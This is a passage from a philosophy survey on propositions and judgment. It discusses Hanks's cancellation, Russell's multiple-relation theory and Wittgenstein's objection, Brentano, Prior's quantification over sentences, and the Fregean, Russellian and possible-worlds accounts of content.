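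Soames might also say that only the type, not Ben's act, is true or false. Ghalbi notes that Hanks has a version of the argument for critics who deny that acts of predication are true or false. In any case, Soames derives the type's truth conditions from what its instances represent, so Ben's act must at least represent the bridge as being some way, and the bridge may not be that way.

### Hanks and cancellation

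In *Structured propositions as types* (2011), Hanks identifies the proposition a declarative sentence expresses with a type of action that a speaker performs in uttering it. To predicate being closed of the bridge is to sort it with the closed things. Someone can do this in thought, by judging, or in speech, by asserting. Reiland, in *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem*, points out that "judging" has a thin sense here. Someone who merely guesses that the bridge is closed also takes a position on whether it is closed, and so judges in Hanks's sense.

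On this account Ann and Dev perform acts of the same type, and an act of that type is true if the bridge is closed. The type is true or false because its instances are. Hanks thinks we use these types to classify mental states and speech acts, so his propositions are rather like the numbers we use to classify masses. For propositions that nobody has ever judged, he has much the same options as Soames. He can say that the types exist without instances, or that they would be true if they existed. Either way, he has to explain their truth by what judgments of those types would be like if anyone made them.

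Ben's case is harder for Hanks to explain than for Soames. When Ben accepts that if the bridge is closed, the bus is late, he seems to predicate being closed of the bridge. On Hanks's account, that would be judging that the bridge is closed, but Ben does not judge this. A second problem is that Ben's argument is valid only if the type that occurs in the conditional is the type he later judges to be true. And when he only imagines the bridge closed while planning his route, his thought contains no "if".

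Hanks answers that the conditional "cancels" the commitment. In *On cancellation*, he considers the similar case of disjunctions, where someone who asserts "A or B" asserts neither A nor B. Reiland objects that cancelling can be understood in two ways, and neither works. If cancelling removes the act of predication altogether, nobody represents the bridge as closed, and "if" has nothing to operate on. The conditional then lacks the content that Ben's other premise is supposed to match, so he can't draw his conclusion. If cancelling removes only the commitment and leaves the representing, then Soames was right that people can represent things without commitment.

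Hanks replies that cancelled predication is "more than predication, not less", an idea he borrows from Michael Dummett's remarks about actors. An actor who says on stage that the bridge is closed does everything that someone asserting it does, but he does it as part of a performance, so nobody holds him to the claim.

Reiland objects that although the stage explains why nobody holds the actor to his words, Hanks has not said what in the word "if" has the same effect. Negation is a harder case for Hanks, because if Carla's judgment that the bridge is not closed contained a judgment that it is closed, she would be contradicting herself. Saying that everyone ignores one of the two judgments would hardly help.

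That objection assumes Hanks means that Carla really makes both judgments. But in *Varieties of cancellation* he describes a cancellation context as one in which someone predicates without thereby judging or asserting. A trainee who signs a practice contract moves her pen as she would on a real one, but her signature does not bind her, so it would be wrong to say that she binds herself and everyone ignores it. We can still say that signing is by nature a way of committing oneself, since nobody could practise it if nobody ever did it for real. Hanks may want to say the same about predicating. He would then have to admit that Ben represents the bridge as closed without commitment, and could insist only that Ben's act is of a type that normally involves commitment, which is a weaker claim than that neutral predication is incoherent.

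Hanks also argues that everyone needs cancellation. Frege held that the form of a declarative sentence contains assertion. Both clauses of a conditional have that form and the speaker asserts neither, so something must cancel the assertion. This shows that Frege has to say something about the grammar of "if". But for Frege the thought never contained assertion, so cancelling the assertion leaves the thought unchanged. Hanks puts the commitment into the content, so cancelling the commitment could change the content. He denies that we need a general theory of why "if", "or" and the theatre all produce cancellation. He says each case is easy to explain on its own, and he rejects the general account that François Recanati offered in 2019.

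Jinho Kang (2017) raised a related difficulty. If Hanks's argument against neutral predication works, it also works against cancelled predication. If the bridge is open, Ben's cancelled act is just as false as a neutral one would be, yet Ben has made no mistake. Lee Seungtaek (2019), writing in Korean, accepts this criticism but thinks Hanks's view can survive it. On Lee's proposal, Ben's cancelled act is neither true nor false, but in performing it he picks out its type, and the rest of his thought is about that type. The type has a truth value, so the conditional as a whole can be true or false. When Ben later judges that the bridge is closed, he performs an uncancelled act of the same type, as his inference requires.

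This seems the best version of Hanks's reply. It explains how a cancelled act can supply what a premise needs, even though the act itself can't serve as a premise. It helps less with Ben's planning, because Ben is thinking about the bridge, not about a type of judgment.

Reiland prefers to do without cancellation. He agrees with Hanks that predicating is a committal act, but thinks people can also grasp a proposition as an object, without judging it. Ben can then accept the conditional by grasping its two parts. Ghalbi objects that this does not account for imagination. When someone imagines that the bridge is closed, she represents the bridge itself as closed. If only predication can represent things, and predication always involves commitment, Reiland needs something like cancellation. He could say that grasping also represents, but then there would be a neutral way of representing the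 bridge, which he and Hanks deny. The same objection applies to Ben's supposition.

There is a similar recent dispute in logic. Some logicians who treat assertion and denial as equally basic put a sign for one or the other in front of every formula in their proofs. Proofs often begin with suppositions, so these logicians appear to suppose assertions and denials. Kürbis, in *Supposition*, argues that this makes no sense, because nobody can put one speech act inside another. Simonelli (2025) defends the practice against him. A successful defence would help Hanks only if it explained what it is to suppose an assertion without falling back on supposing its neutral content. This is difficult because the mathematician who supposes that there is a largest whole number needs for her proof that there is such a number, not that anyone has asserted it.

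### Are these views psychologistic?

None of these theories makes truth depend on what people think, so they all avoid Frege's and Husserl's main objection to psychologism. On each theory, what Ann judges is true only if the bridge is closed, whatever she and her neighbours believe.

The theories do not make content depend on particular people either, as long as Moltmann treats what people share as kinds of product. *Logic and Formal Ontology* describes Husserl's species as kinds of act that could in principle have instances at any time or place.

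A type of mental act counts as non-psychical by the definition used so far, because it is not a mental event, a part of one or a product of one. Only Moltmann's individual products are psychical in that sense. But the definition overlooks a difference between Soames and Frege. Nobody could say what Soames's proposition is without mentioning what thinkers do, whereas Frege thought he could say what a thought is without mentioning thinkers. Barry Smith asks whether Husserl's theory, which also starts from acts, avoids the pitfalls of psychologism. It avoids those that Husserl himself pointed out, but it still makes contents depend on kinds of mental act. This dependence is harmless to logic, and only Frege's stronger view would exclude it.

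A follower of Frege can still question whether acts of predication explain propositions, as Soames and Hanks claim, rather than the reverse. Ann's acts at noon belong to many types, such as thinking about a bridge and thinking while cold. Soames picks out the right type as the one whose instances are acts of predicating being closed of the bridge. The Fregean will reply that predicating being closed of the bridge is just thinking the thought that it is closed, so Soames has used the thought to identify the type. To answer this objection, Soames and Hanks have to say what predicating is without mentioning propositions. Reiland suggests that such an account might begin with perception, which links a thinker causally to an object and so allows her to refer to it. But even if a causal link explains how Ann refers to the bridge, it does not explain how she represents it as closed.

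## False judgments and theories without propositions

Suppose workmen left the barrier across the road by mistake and the bridge is open. Ann judges that the bridge is closed, so her judgment is false. According to the relation claim, judging is a relation between a thinker and what she judges, and a relation seems to require that both exist. Ann can't stand next to a wall if there is no wall, and it is hard to see how she can be related to the closure of the bridge if the bridge isn't closed.

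In the symposium *Facts and Propositions* by Ramsey and Moore (1927), Frank Ramsey lists what might be on the objective side of his judgment that Caesar was murdered: Caesar, Caesar's murder, Caesar and murder as separate items, the proposition that Caesar was murdered, or the fact that he was. Ann's judgment is false, so the same list for her can't include the bridge's closure or the fact that the bridge is closed, since neither exists. It can still include the bridge, the bridge and being closed as separate items, and the proposition that the bridge is closed, which exists whether or not it is true. Russell first chose the proposition and later the separate items.

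### False propositions as part of the world

Meinong thought that every judgment, even a false one, has an objective. By 1904 he held that an objective "subsists" (his word for having a timeless kind of being) only if it is a fact. If the bridge is open, the objective that it is closed does not subsist. But Meinong also held that people can think about things that have no being of any kind, such as a golden mountain, and that these things still have properties. So Ann can judge an objective that has no being. This removes the difficulty by denying that a relation can hold only between things that have being, which many philosophers find harder to accept than the difficulty.

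Russell disagreed. In 1904 he held that every proposition has being, whether it is true or false. G. E. Moore had already published a similar view in *The Nature of Judgment* (1899), where he criticised the idealist F. H. Bradley. Bradley had said that in judging we use a meaning, which the mind cuts off from the content of its own ideas. Moore objected that nobody can cut off part of an idea without already knowing what the idea is like. On Bradley's theory, knowing this takes another judgment, which requires cutting off part of a second idea, and so on without end, so nobody could ever make a judgment. But the regress starts only if cutting off part of an idea requires a judgment about it. Bradley could deny that, since a child can attend to the red of a ball without first judging that the ball is red.

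Moore thought a proposition consists of "concepts", which he took to be non-mental. Concepts never change, and it makes no difference to them whether anyone thinks of them. A proposition is true or false depending on how its concepts are related, but Moore thought nobody could define the relation that makes it true. We just have to recognise it. He rejected the suggestion that a true proposition is one whose combination of concepts exists, because 2 + 2 = 4 is true whether or not there are two of anything. He added that defining truth in terms of what exists would be circular, since the definition would itself have to be true. That is a weak reason, because a dictionary can define "word" even though the definition consists of words. Moore concluded that the world itself is made of concepts, and admitted that his theory must seem paradoxical.

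Asay, in *Russell on Truth*, sets out Russell's reasons for thinking that false judgments have objects too. One was that this seemed plain when he considered what judging is like, and another was the sharing argument. A third used logic. Suppose Ann judges truly that she is in Leeds and that she is in Yorkshire:

1. Both judgments are true, so both have objects.
2. So the judgment that if she is in Leeds, she is in Yorkshire has an object.
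3. That judgment is equivalent to the judgment that if she is not in Yorkshire, she is not in Leeds, so this has an object too.
4. Its parts, that she is not in Yorkshire and that she is not in Leeds, must then also have objects, and both are false.

Step 4 assumes that the object of a complex judgment has a part for each clause. Russell later gave up this assumption. In his 1918 lectures *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, he says that the truth of "*p* or *q*" depends on the separate facts about *p* and about *q*, and doesn't require a disjunctive fact.

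Asay reports that in 1904 Russell thought the difference between true and false propositions needs no more explanation than the difference between red and white roses. On this view, truth and falsehood are unanalysable properties, and a fact is a proposition that is true. Russell immediately saw that this makes everyone's preference for true beliefs seem as arbitrary as a preference for red roses. He thought it would not help to reply that true propositions express facts and false ones do not. Since he identified facts with true propositions, the reply would mean only that true propositions are true.

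Asay uses the example of Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once believed orbited between Mercury and the Sun. Russell's theory requires that Vulcan's existence and its non-existence both be objects that have being. Yet those astronomers were wrong because only Vulcan's non-existence is real.

### Why Moore and Russell changed their minds

By 1910 Russell no longer believed in false objectives. He gives two reasons in an essay in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). The first, which he admits is not decisive, is that the phrase "that Charles I died in his bed" seems incomplete. Unlike "Socrates", it doesn't name anything, and it makes full sense only when we add something like "I believe". The second is that if false judgments have objectives, the world contains falsehoods that don't depend on anyone's judging. Russell finds this almost incredible, because he thinks there could be no falsehood without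 minds to make mistakes. The view would also leave the difference between truth and falsehood a mystery.

Bolzano could answer the point about mistakes by saying that the mistake lies in judging a false proposition, which takes a mind, and not in the proposition itself. The complaint about mystery is more serious, but it depends on identifying facts with true propositions. Someone who separates them can say that the proposition Ann judges exists but is false because the bridge is open, so no fact matches it and there is no need for a false fact. According to Asay, Russell noticed this possibility in 1904, but he could not see what a proposition would be if it was not the fact. Moore and Russell had built propositions out of the things they are about, or out of concepts that also make up those things. If Ann's proposition consists of the bridge and being closed, joined together, it is hard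 to say how it differs from the bridge's being closed. Frege did not have this difficulty, because what he called thoughts do not contain the objects they are about, such as the bridge.

So the problem of falsehood shows that what Ann judges is neither the closure of the bridge nor the fact that it is closed. To conclude that she judges no single thing, we would also need to argue that propositions could not be distinct from facts.

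Moore also changed his mind. In lectures in London in 1910 and 1911, he said that there are no such things as propositions, though he admitted that he could not analyse belief without them. He never reprinted the 1899 paper. Briceño (2021) quotes his later remark that it must have been "full of confusions", though Moore thought there was probably some good in it.

One could say that only true judgments have objectives. Russell replied that true and false judgments would then differ in themselves, so we could tell whether a judgment was true just by examining it. This follows only if people can always recognise what kind of relation they are in. A traveller who sees an oasis is related to some water, and a traveller who sees a mirage isn't, but neither can tell which of them she is by examining her experience. Still, Ann's state of mind when she judges falsely needs some explanation, and saying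 that it has no objective doesn't explain it.

### Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio

Russell's solution was that Ann judges no one thing. *Truth and Falsehood* (1912), a chapter of his *Problems of Philosophy*, explains this with Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. If the belief were a relation between Othello and Desdemona's love for Cassio, there would have to be such a love, and the belief would be true. Russell says instead that believing relates Othello to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio. All three exist, whether or not Desdemona loves Cassio. We can write this as

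J(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

where J is the relation of judging. Similarly, Ann's judgment is J(Ann, the bridge, being closed). Neither formula contains a proposition.

Relations with more than two terms are common. York is between London and Edinburgh, and nothing could be between them if they were the only places in the world. Jealousy involves three people. Russell uses it to make the same point about error, since a man can be jealous of his wife's love for another man when there is no such love.

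J is a single relation that holds among all four terms together. Othello is no doubt aware of Desdemona, of loving and of Cassio, but those are three separate facts about him, and someone could be aware of all three things without believing anything about them. Russell compares the belief to a building in which loving is one of the bricks and believing is the cement that holds them together.

Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio is true if, besides the belief, there is a second complex, Desdemona's love for Cassio, in which loving unites the two. If there is no such complex, the belief is false. Othello isn't part of the second complex, so he can't make his belief true by believing it. This satisfies Frege and Husserl's main requirement for any theory of judgment, that being right must differ from being thought right.

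But Russell had given up the independence claim. He says a world of mere matter would contain facts but no truths, because only beliefs and statements are true or false. So he would have said there was a fact about the uncounted blossoms on Bolzano's tree, but no truth.

Russell thought the theory also explains why judgments can be wrong even though perceptions cannot. Someone who sees a knife to the left of a book perceives one complex object, which must exist for her to perceive it. When she judges that the knife is to the left of the book, she has the knife, the book and the spatial relation before her mind separately, whether or not they are united. The explanation assumes that hallucinations are accurate perceptions from which people draw false conclusions, and Russell did not argue for this in the essay.

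### Order and nonsense

Othello could also have judged that Cassio loves Desdemona. That judgment has the same four terms as his judgment that Desdemona loves Cassio, so something other than the terms has to distinguish the two judgments. Landini (1991) calls this the narrow direction problem in *A New Interpretation of Russell's Multiple-Relation Theory of Judgment*.

In 1910 Russell said that when Othello falsely judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, he has loving before his mind with a direction, as going from Desdemona to Cassio. But loving always goes from the lover to the person loved, so this direction alone does not determine that Desdemona is the lover. If Othello instead has loving *from Desdemona to Cassio* before his mind, this seems to be the love that does not exist.

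In 1912 Russell moved the direction from loving to judging. He said that judging puts its terms in an order, so that J(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio) differs from J(Othello, Cassio, loving, Desdemona). The first is true if loving unites Desdemona and Cassio in the same order. This distinguishes the two judgments, but it doesn't explain why the order of the terms should settle who has to love whom for the judgment to be true. A guest list that puts Ann before Dev means that Ann sits on Dev's left only if whoever wrote it was following a rule to that effect. Russell could say that judging just is the relation for which such a rule holds, but that assumes what he needed to explain.

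Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student, raised a different objection in 1913. Loving appears in the formula as one more object, alongside Desdemona and Cassio. Nothing in the formula prevents loving and Desdemona from changing places, which would give J(Othello, loving, Desdemona, Cassio). Othello would then be judging that loving Desdemonas Cassio, which is nonsense rather than a false judgment. Wittgenstein's own example was a judgment that this table penholders the book, and he held that a correct theory must make such a judgment impossible.

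*Propositions, Truth, and Belief* (Hochberg 2000) quotes a letter in which Wittgenstein told Russell that from "A judges that *a* has the relation R to *b*" it must follow, without any other premise, that *a* either has or lacks that relation to *b*. If Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, then either she loves him or she doesn't. But "loving either Desdemonas Cassio or doesn't", which treats Desdemona as the relation, is nonsense. So an analysis of judgment has to ensure that the things judged about can combine into something true or false, and listing them doesn't ensure this.

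Russell could add that one of the objects must be a relation and the other two must be of a kind it can relate. But this adds a premise, which Wittgenstein had ruled out. Landini also argues that Russell meant the theory of judgment to explain the hierarchy of kinds of statement in *Principia Mathematica*. If so, it would be hard for him to use that hierarchy to decide which judgments are possible. Landini warns, though, that it is still uncertain exactly what Wittgenstein's criticism was.

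Russell may have a better reply. Marriage by its nature holds only between people, so we need no further premise to explain why nobody is married to the number seven. Likewise, judging might be a relation that can hold only among items that fit together. But whether the items fit together depends on whether they would make up something true or false. The restriction on judging then seems to rely on the idea of a proposition, which the theory was supposed to do without.

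In a manuscript of 1913, Russell added what he called the logical form to the things that the thinker is related to. For Othello's belief, this would be the form that any two things have when one is related to the other, or "something has some relation to something". The form may show how a relation and two things fit together in general. But it is a fifth item, and something still has to combine it with the other four. It also doesn't determine whether Desdemona or Cassio is the lover, since the judgment has the same form either way. Hochberg points out that Russell saw part of this difficulty himself when he wrote that a person could be acquainted with all the constituents and with the form without understanding the proposition.

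Russell stopped work on the book in June 1913. In the 1918 lectures he said that his earlier theory had been "a little unduly simple" in treating loving as an object like Desdemona and Cassio. The verb "loves" has to work as a verb in Othello's belief, and it seems to relate Desdemona and Cassio when in fact it doesn't. He also thought that believing could not be the same relation in every case, because beliefs of different forms involve different numbers and kinds of terms. He still denied that beliefs are relations to propositions, and called it "monstrous" to suppose that the world contains false propositions as well as facts.

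### Supposing and compound judgments

The theory easily handles Ben's simplest supposition. When Ben supposes that the bridge is closed, the relation of supposing holds among Ben, the bridge and being closed, written S(Ben, the bridge, being closed). After Ann's call he judges that it is closed, and the relation of judging holds among the same objects, written J(Ben, the bridge, being closed).

In 1913 Russell tried to say what the two have in common. According to Hochberg, he considered what is left when we ignore both the thinker and her attitude. This is the fact that *some* subject has *some* relation to the bridge, to being closed and to their form, and Russell proposed to call it the proposition. It is the same whether Ann judges that the bridge is closed, Ben supposes it or Carla doubts it. But if nobody has any attitude involving these objects, we cannot be sure that there is such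 a proposition. Russell called this objection serious but couldn't think of a better definition. On this account, the proposition is a general fact about attitudes such as Ann's, so it depends on mental acts, and her judging is not a relation to it.

The conditional about the bus is harder. To judge it, Ben must be related to the bridge, being closed, the bus and being late, and also to "if". Is "if" another object, like the bridge? Landini quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's version of this question, which is whether someone who judges that A is not to the right of B is related to *not* as well as to A, B and being to the right of.

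Sometimes a compound judgment divides into simpler ones. Someone who judges that the bridge is closed and the bus is late judges that the bridge is closed and judges that the bus is late. But someone can judge that the bridge is closed *or* the bus is late without making either of those judgments. Someone can likewise judge that a conditional is true without judging that its parts are, so Russell cannot analyse Ben's judgment as two judgments.

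General judgments raise a similar problem. If Ben judges that all the buses are late, no single complex corresponds to his judgment. *Principia Mathematica* says that there are as many corresponding complexes as there are cases, and that a general judgment is therefore true in a different sense from a judgment about one bus. That may explain what makes Ben's judgment true, but not what his mind is related to when he makes it. Nino Cocchiarella's interpretation adds abstract logical items to the terms of the relation, including one that corresponds to "if". Landini doubts that Russell accepted such items. Without something like them, the theory covers only the simplest judgments and doesn't allow Ben to suppose a conditional to see what follows from it.

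According to van der Schaar's *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject* (2025), the multiple-relation theory is being revived, and Peter Hanks is among those who take it as a model. Hanks keeps the idea that the thinker brings together the bridge and the property of being closed, but he explains this as an act of sorting instead of a relation in which the property is one of the objects. This is closer to Russell's 1918 view that the verb has to work as a verb.

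### Contents made of images and words

Russell had a different theory by 1919 and developed it further over the next two years. He had come to doubt that experience reveals a subject, a "self" that performs acts of judging. Without a subject, J has no first term, so he needed another account of belief.

Russell now held that what a person believes consists of images, words or sensations occurring in her at the time, including at least one image or word. Someone who remembers a room may have an image of the window to the left of an image of the door. She believes this content when a feeling of memory, expectation or bare assent is attached to it in the right way. The fact that makes her belief true or false lies outside the belief. Russell called the content a proposition, so on this view a proposition occurs in a believer. But he also counted as propositions the contents of beliefs that nobody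 has but somebody could have.

Treating the content of a belief as something in the mind, such as an image, removes the problem of falsehood. Suppose Ann believes that a bridge is closed when it is open. Her image of a closed bridge is still in her mind, so the content of her belief exists even though it is false. Russell said that a true belief points towards a fact and a false belief points away from one. Ann's belief points away from the fact that the bridge is not closed, so Russell had to accept negative facts.

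The theory also gives a good answer to the problem of order for images. The image of the window is to the left of the image of the door, and if the belief is true, the window is to the left of the door too. But this works for few other relations. An image of the sun may be no brighter than an image of the moon. In the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio", loving doesn't relate the words. The word "loves" stands between the two names, and a rule of English makes the first name stand for the lover. Also, no image shows a window merely *not* being to the left of a door, so Russell said that people can disbelieve an image or put the negative into words.

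When Ben supposes that the bridge is closed, he can have the same kind of content without the feeling of assent. Russell argued that believing a content must add something to merely considering it, because the two have different effects. Someone who believes there is an escaped tiger in the street behaves differently from someone who only considers the possibility.

The sharing argument causes Russell more trouble. Ann's images occur only in Ann, and if Dev thinks in words, the contents of their beliefs are not alike. Russell could say that the two beliefs have the same objective reference, meaning that the same fact would make both true and both point the same way relative to that fact. But then Ann and Dev share what their images and words mean, not the content in Russell's sense, and Russell explained meaning mainly by associations and causes. His view was now close to Twardowski's, since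 contents belonged to one mind at one time, and Russell had to explain how they come to be about anything.

### Brentano's acceptance and rejection

Brentano had avoided propositions in 1874 with a simpler account of judgment than Russell's. On his view, a person who judges thinks of one thing and accepts or rejects it. Adding "exists" only expresses the acceptance. He therefore tried to restate other judgments as judgments of existence. Someone who judges that some man is sick accepts a sick man, and someone who judges that all men are mortal rejects an immortal man.

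Ann, then, accepts a closed bridge, although there isn't one. This seems to raise the problem of falsehood again, since she is related to something that doesn't exist. In 1911 Brentano replied that thinking of something is only similar to a relation. If Ann is taller than Dev, both of them must exist, but if she thinks of a closed bridge, only Ann has to exist. Brentano thus denies the relation claim outright, but his reply doesn't explain what thinking of a closed bridge is instead.

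Conditionals are a good test of the theory, because someone can accept a conditional without accepting or rejecting what its "if" clause mentions. Brentano restated "If a man behaves badly, he harms himself" as the rejection of a badly behaving man who does not harm himself. Similarly, Ben can reject a closed bridge with a punctual bus. If he then accepts the closed bridge, he has to reject the punctual bus, so the bus must be late if it is running. Ben first rejects a combination that includes the closed bridge, then accepts the closed bridge itself. His argument doesn't equivocate, because he has the same thing in mind both times.

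An argument with a negative "if" clause works less well:

1. If there is no barrier, there is no diversion.
2. There is no barrier.
3. So there is no diversion.

Brentano can say that someone who accepts the first premise rejects a diversion without a barrier. In accepting the second premise she rejects a barrier, and in accepting the conclusion she rejects a diversion. These rejections fit together, because if there is no barrier anywhere, any diversion would be one without a barrier. But the "no" in the second premise expresses the act of rejecting, while the "no" in the first has become "without", which is part of what she rejects. Frege used an argument of this kind to show that negation must be part of the content. If Brentano allows negation in the content of the first premise, he needs a reason not to allow it in the second.

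Brentano could reply that "a diversion without a barrier" is short for "a diversion that exists when it is correct to reject a barrier". That gives rejecting a role in both premises. But the thinker then has to think about correct judgments to understand a simple conditional about a road. She also has to entertain the idea that a judgment is correct without making that judgment, and "that it is correct to reject a barrier" looks very much like a proposition.

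### Prior's analysis and everything that Ben said

For Prior, "Ann believes that" works like "it is not the case that", because both go in front of a sentence to make a longer one. People don't ordinarily think that "It is not the case that the bridge is closed" requires a false entity for "the bridge is closed" to name. On Prior's analysis, "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" doesn't require an entity for those words to name either, whether her belief is true or false.

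This analysis keeps Russell's conclusion that Ann judges no single thing, but drops his list of objects. In "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio", "loves" is still a verb, and the word order shows who is supposed to love whom. The analysis also meets Wittgenstein's requirement, because only a meaningful sentence can follow "Othello believes that". The whole sentence therefore makes sense only if it also makes sense to say that Desdemona either loves Cassio or doesn't. Compound beliefs are no harder to analyze, since "if the bridge is closed, the bus is late" is also a sentence.

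However, people don't always state the belief that they are talking about. Consider this argument:

1. Ann believes everything Ben said.
2. Ben said that the bridge is closed.
3. So Ann believes that the bridge is closed.

The argument is plainly valid, and a defender of the relation claim has a simple explanation of why. The first premise means that for every thing *x*, if Ben said *x*, Ann believes *x*, and the second mentions one of these things. If there are no such things, it is not obvious what "everything" covers. This is a particular problem for Russell's multiple-relation theory, because Ben's remarks may have had different numbers of constituents, put together in different ways.

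Prior reads the first premise as "For every *p*, if Ben said that *p*, then Ann believes that *p*". The letter *p* takes the place of a sentence, not a name. Replacing *p* with "the bridge is closed" gives "If Ben said that the bridge is closed, then Ann believes that the bridge is closed". Together with the second premise, this entails the conclusion. So Prior can explain why the argument is valid just as well as his opponent can.

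W. V. Quine objected to quantifiers of this kind. He thought that "for every" makes sense only when it ranges over objects, so its variables must stand where names can stand. On this view, anyone who uses "for every *p*" treats sentences as names of something, presumably propositions. Prior answered that a general statement need not bring in objects that its instances do not mention. If Ann is brave and Ben is not, then Ann is something that Ben is not, namely brave. The conclusion generalises from the adjective "brave", and someone who didn't believe in an object called bravery could accept it as readily as the premise. English also has "somehow" and "somewhere", which generalise from phrases like "by train" and "in Leeds", but it has no such word for sentences, so Prior suggested inventing "somewhether" and "anywhether". We can also generalise from sentences in ordinary English, a little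 awkwardly, by saying that however Ben said things were, Ann believes they are.

Prior thought that we understand these quantifiers by using them. He did not explain "for every *p*" as meaning that every sentence we could put for *p* gives a true result, because he did not want what can be said or thought to depend on the sentences of a particular language. For example, Ben may have said something in Portuguese for which English has no sentence, and Ann may not believe it. The first premise would then be false even though all its English instances were true. A follower of Quine will say that if "for every *p*" covers cases for which we have no sentence, it must range over something. Prior can reply that this assumes that all generality is about objects, which he denies. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

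Other reports are harder for Prior to paraphrase. If Dev believes Goldbach's conjecture, Prior can say that for some *p*, Goldbach conjectured that *p* and Dev believes that *p*. But Goldbach may have made several conjectures, so Prior must also specify which one Dev believes. To report that Ann believes exactly two of the things Ben said, Prior needs a way to say whether saying that *p* is the same as saying that *q*. He can introduce a connective that joins the two sentences without identifying two objects. But he must then explain when the connective holds, just as his opponent must explain when propositions are identical.

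Quantifying over everything that someone said also leads to a puzzle, which Prior described in 1961. Suppose Ben says that everything he says today is false. If this remark is true, it is also false, because it is one of the things he says today. So it is false, which means that something he says today is true. That can't be this remark, so he must also say something else today. It seems to follow by logic alone that Ben cannot make this remark and say nothing else that day. The hierarchy in *Principia Mathematica* blocks the argument by preventing a remark about all of Ben's remarks from applying to itself. But the puzzle is no reason to prefer propositions to Prior's quantifiers, because it arises in the same way if "everything" ranges over propositions.

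So neither false judgments nor general statements about what people believe establish the relation claim. Prior can even restate much of what Bolzano wanted to say about the tree. For some *p*, the tree bore so many blossoms if and only if *p*, nobody has ever thought that *p*, and *p*. This means that things were a certain way although nobody thought so, and it does not mention a proposition. But Prior's grammar does not explain what it is about Ann that makes it right to put "the bridge is closed", rather than some other sentence, after "Ann believes that".

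## Which proposition is believed, and what it is about

Someone sees Venus after sunset, calls it by its old name "Hesperus", and judges that Hesperus is bright. Before dawn she sees it again, calls it "Phosphorus", and judges that Phosphorus is bright, without knowing that she has seen the same planet twice. Frege and the early Russell agreed that what she judges is not mental, but their theories differ on whether she has judged the same thing twice. Their agreement doesn't settle the question, because there is more than one non-mental thing she might have judged. The sharing argument doesn't settle it either, since it starts from cases in which everyone already agrees that two judgments have the same content.

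### Worlds, things and senses

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis identify the proposition that the bridge is closed with the set of possible worlds in which it is closed. When Ann believes this proposition, she takes the actual world to be in that set.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two other accounts. On the Russellian account, a proposition is a structure made of things and properties, in this case ⟨being closed, the bridge⟩. On the Fregean account, it is made of senses, which are ways of thinking of those things and properties. For the ancient Babylonians, for example, the sense of "Hesperus" was roughly *the star that shines in the evening*, and the sense of "Phosphorus" was roughly *the star that shines in the morning*.

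Only the Fregean account separates the two judgments about Venus. Both names stand for Venus, so on the Russellian account both judgments have the content ⟨being bright, Venus⟩. They also have the same content if propositions are sets of possible worlds. Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a name stands for the same thing whichever possible world we use it to describe. Mars might have been the brightest object in the evening sky, but Hesperus would still have been Venus. So Hesperus is bright in exactly the worlds where Phosphorus is.

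"2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime" are both true in every possible world. If propositions are sets of worlds, the two sentences express the same proposition, so a child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes Euclid's theorem about primes. On both the Russellian and Fregean accounts, the sentences express different propositions. On the Russellian account, this is because the first proposition is a structure containing the number 2 and addition, while the second contains the property of being prime.

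The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gave an example that is awkward for Frege, and Moltmann repeats it in *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects*. John believes what his five-year-old son believes, that five plus five is ten. But John presumably thinks of five and ten in ways that his son can't yet.

| Beliefs compared | Sets of worlds | Structures of things and properties | Structures of senses |
|---|---|---|---|
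| "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" | Same | Same | Different |
| "2 + 2 = 4" and "There is no largest prime" | Same | Different | Different |
| John's and his son's belief that 5 + 5 = 10 | Same | Same | Different, if they think of the numbers differently |

Treating propositions as sets of worlds also causes trouble for beliefs that aren't about arithmetic. The bridge is closed in exactly the worlds in which the bridge is closed *and* there is no largest prime, so on this view the two claims are the same proposition. If Ann believes the first, she believes the second. And if people who believe an "and" claim also believe both its parts, Ann believes that there is no largest prime and, by the same reasoning, every other truth of mathematics. Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, notes a related problem. It is plausibly irrational to believe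 something while suspending judgment about its negation. But it seems rational to be sure that it is either raining or not raining while being unsure about some obscure mathematical claim that is in fact false. If propositions are sets of worlds, the mathematical claim is the negation of the claim about rain, because the false claim and that negation are both true in no world.

Stalnaker replies that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant about sentences. The child does not know that the words "there is no largest prime" express the proposition that is true in every world. This is a contingent fact about English, so it holds in only some worlds. But a student can learn this fact from a teacher she trusts without understanding why there is no largest prime. And on this view Euclid, who wrote in Greek, would have discovered something different from what an English schoolgirl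 discovers when she works through the same proof.

Some defenders of the Russellian account, including Nathan Salmon, accept that a Babylonian who believed that Hesperus is bright also believed that Phosphorus is bright, although she would not have put it that way. Russell's theory of descriptions, published in 1905, offers a way to avoid this result. If "Hesperus" is short for "the star that shines in the evening", the proposition that Hesperus is bright contains the property of shining in the evening instead of Venus, so the two judgments differ.

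Frege could reply to Schiffer that John and his son share a sense for "five", and that John merely knows more about the number. He then needs a rule for when two ways of thinking count as the same sense. His usual test is whether someone who understands two sentences could rationally accept one and doubt the other. The Babylonian can do this with "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright", so they express different thoughts. But the test compares sentences that one person understands, so it doesn't tell us whether Ann's way of thinking of the bridge has the same sense as Dev's. Frege's account therefore handles the Babylonian's case best, but it also makes it hardest to know that two people have ever judged the same thing, even though his argument started from the idea that people can.

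The accounts also differ on inference. Suppose the Babylonian accepts that if Hesperus is bright, the sky is clear, and then judges that Phosphorus is bright. On the Russellian account, she has all she needs to conclude that the sky is clear, because her judgment has the same content as the "if" clause. On Frege's account, she also needs the premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which explains why she doesn't draw the conclusion even though it must be true if her beliefs are true.

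### What a belief is about

Two beliefs can be about the same bridge and differ in content, as Ann's beliefs that it is closed and that it is old do. Two beliefs can also be true in the same worlds and differ in what they are about. Compare:

1. The bridge is closed.
2. The bridge is closed, and the mill is either running or not running.

Only the second is about the mill as well as the bridge. Ann can believe the first without ever having heard of the mill.

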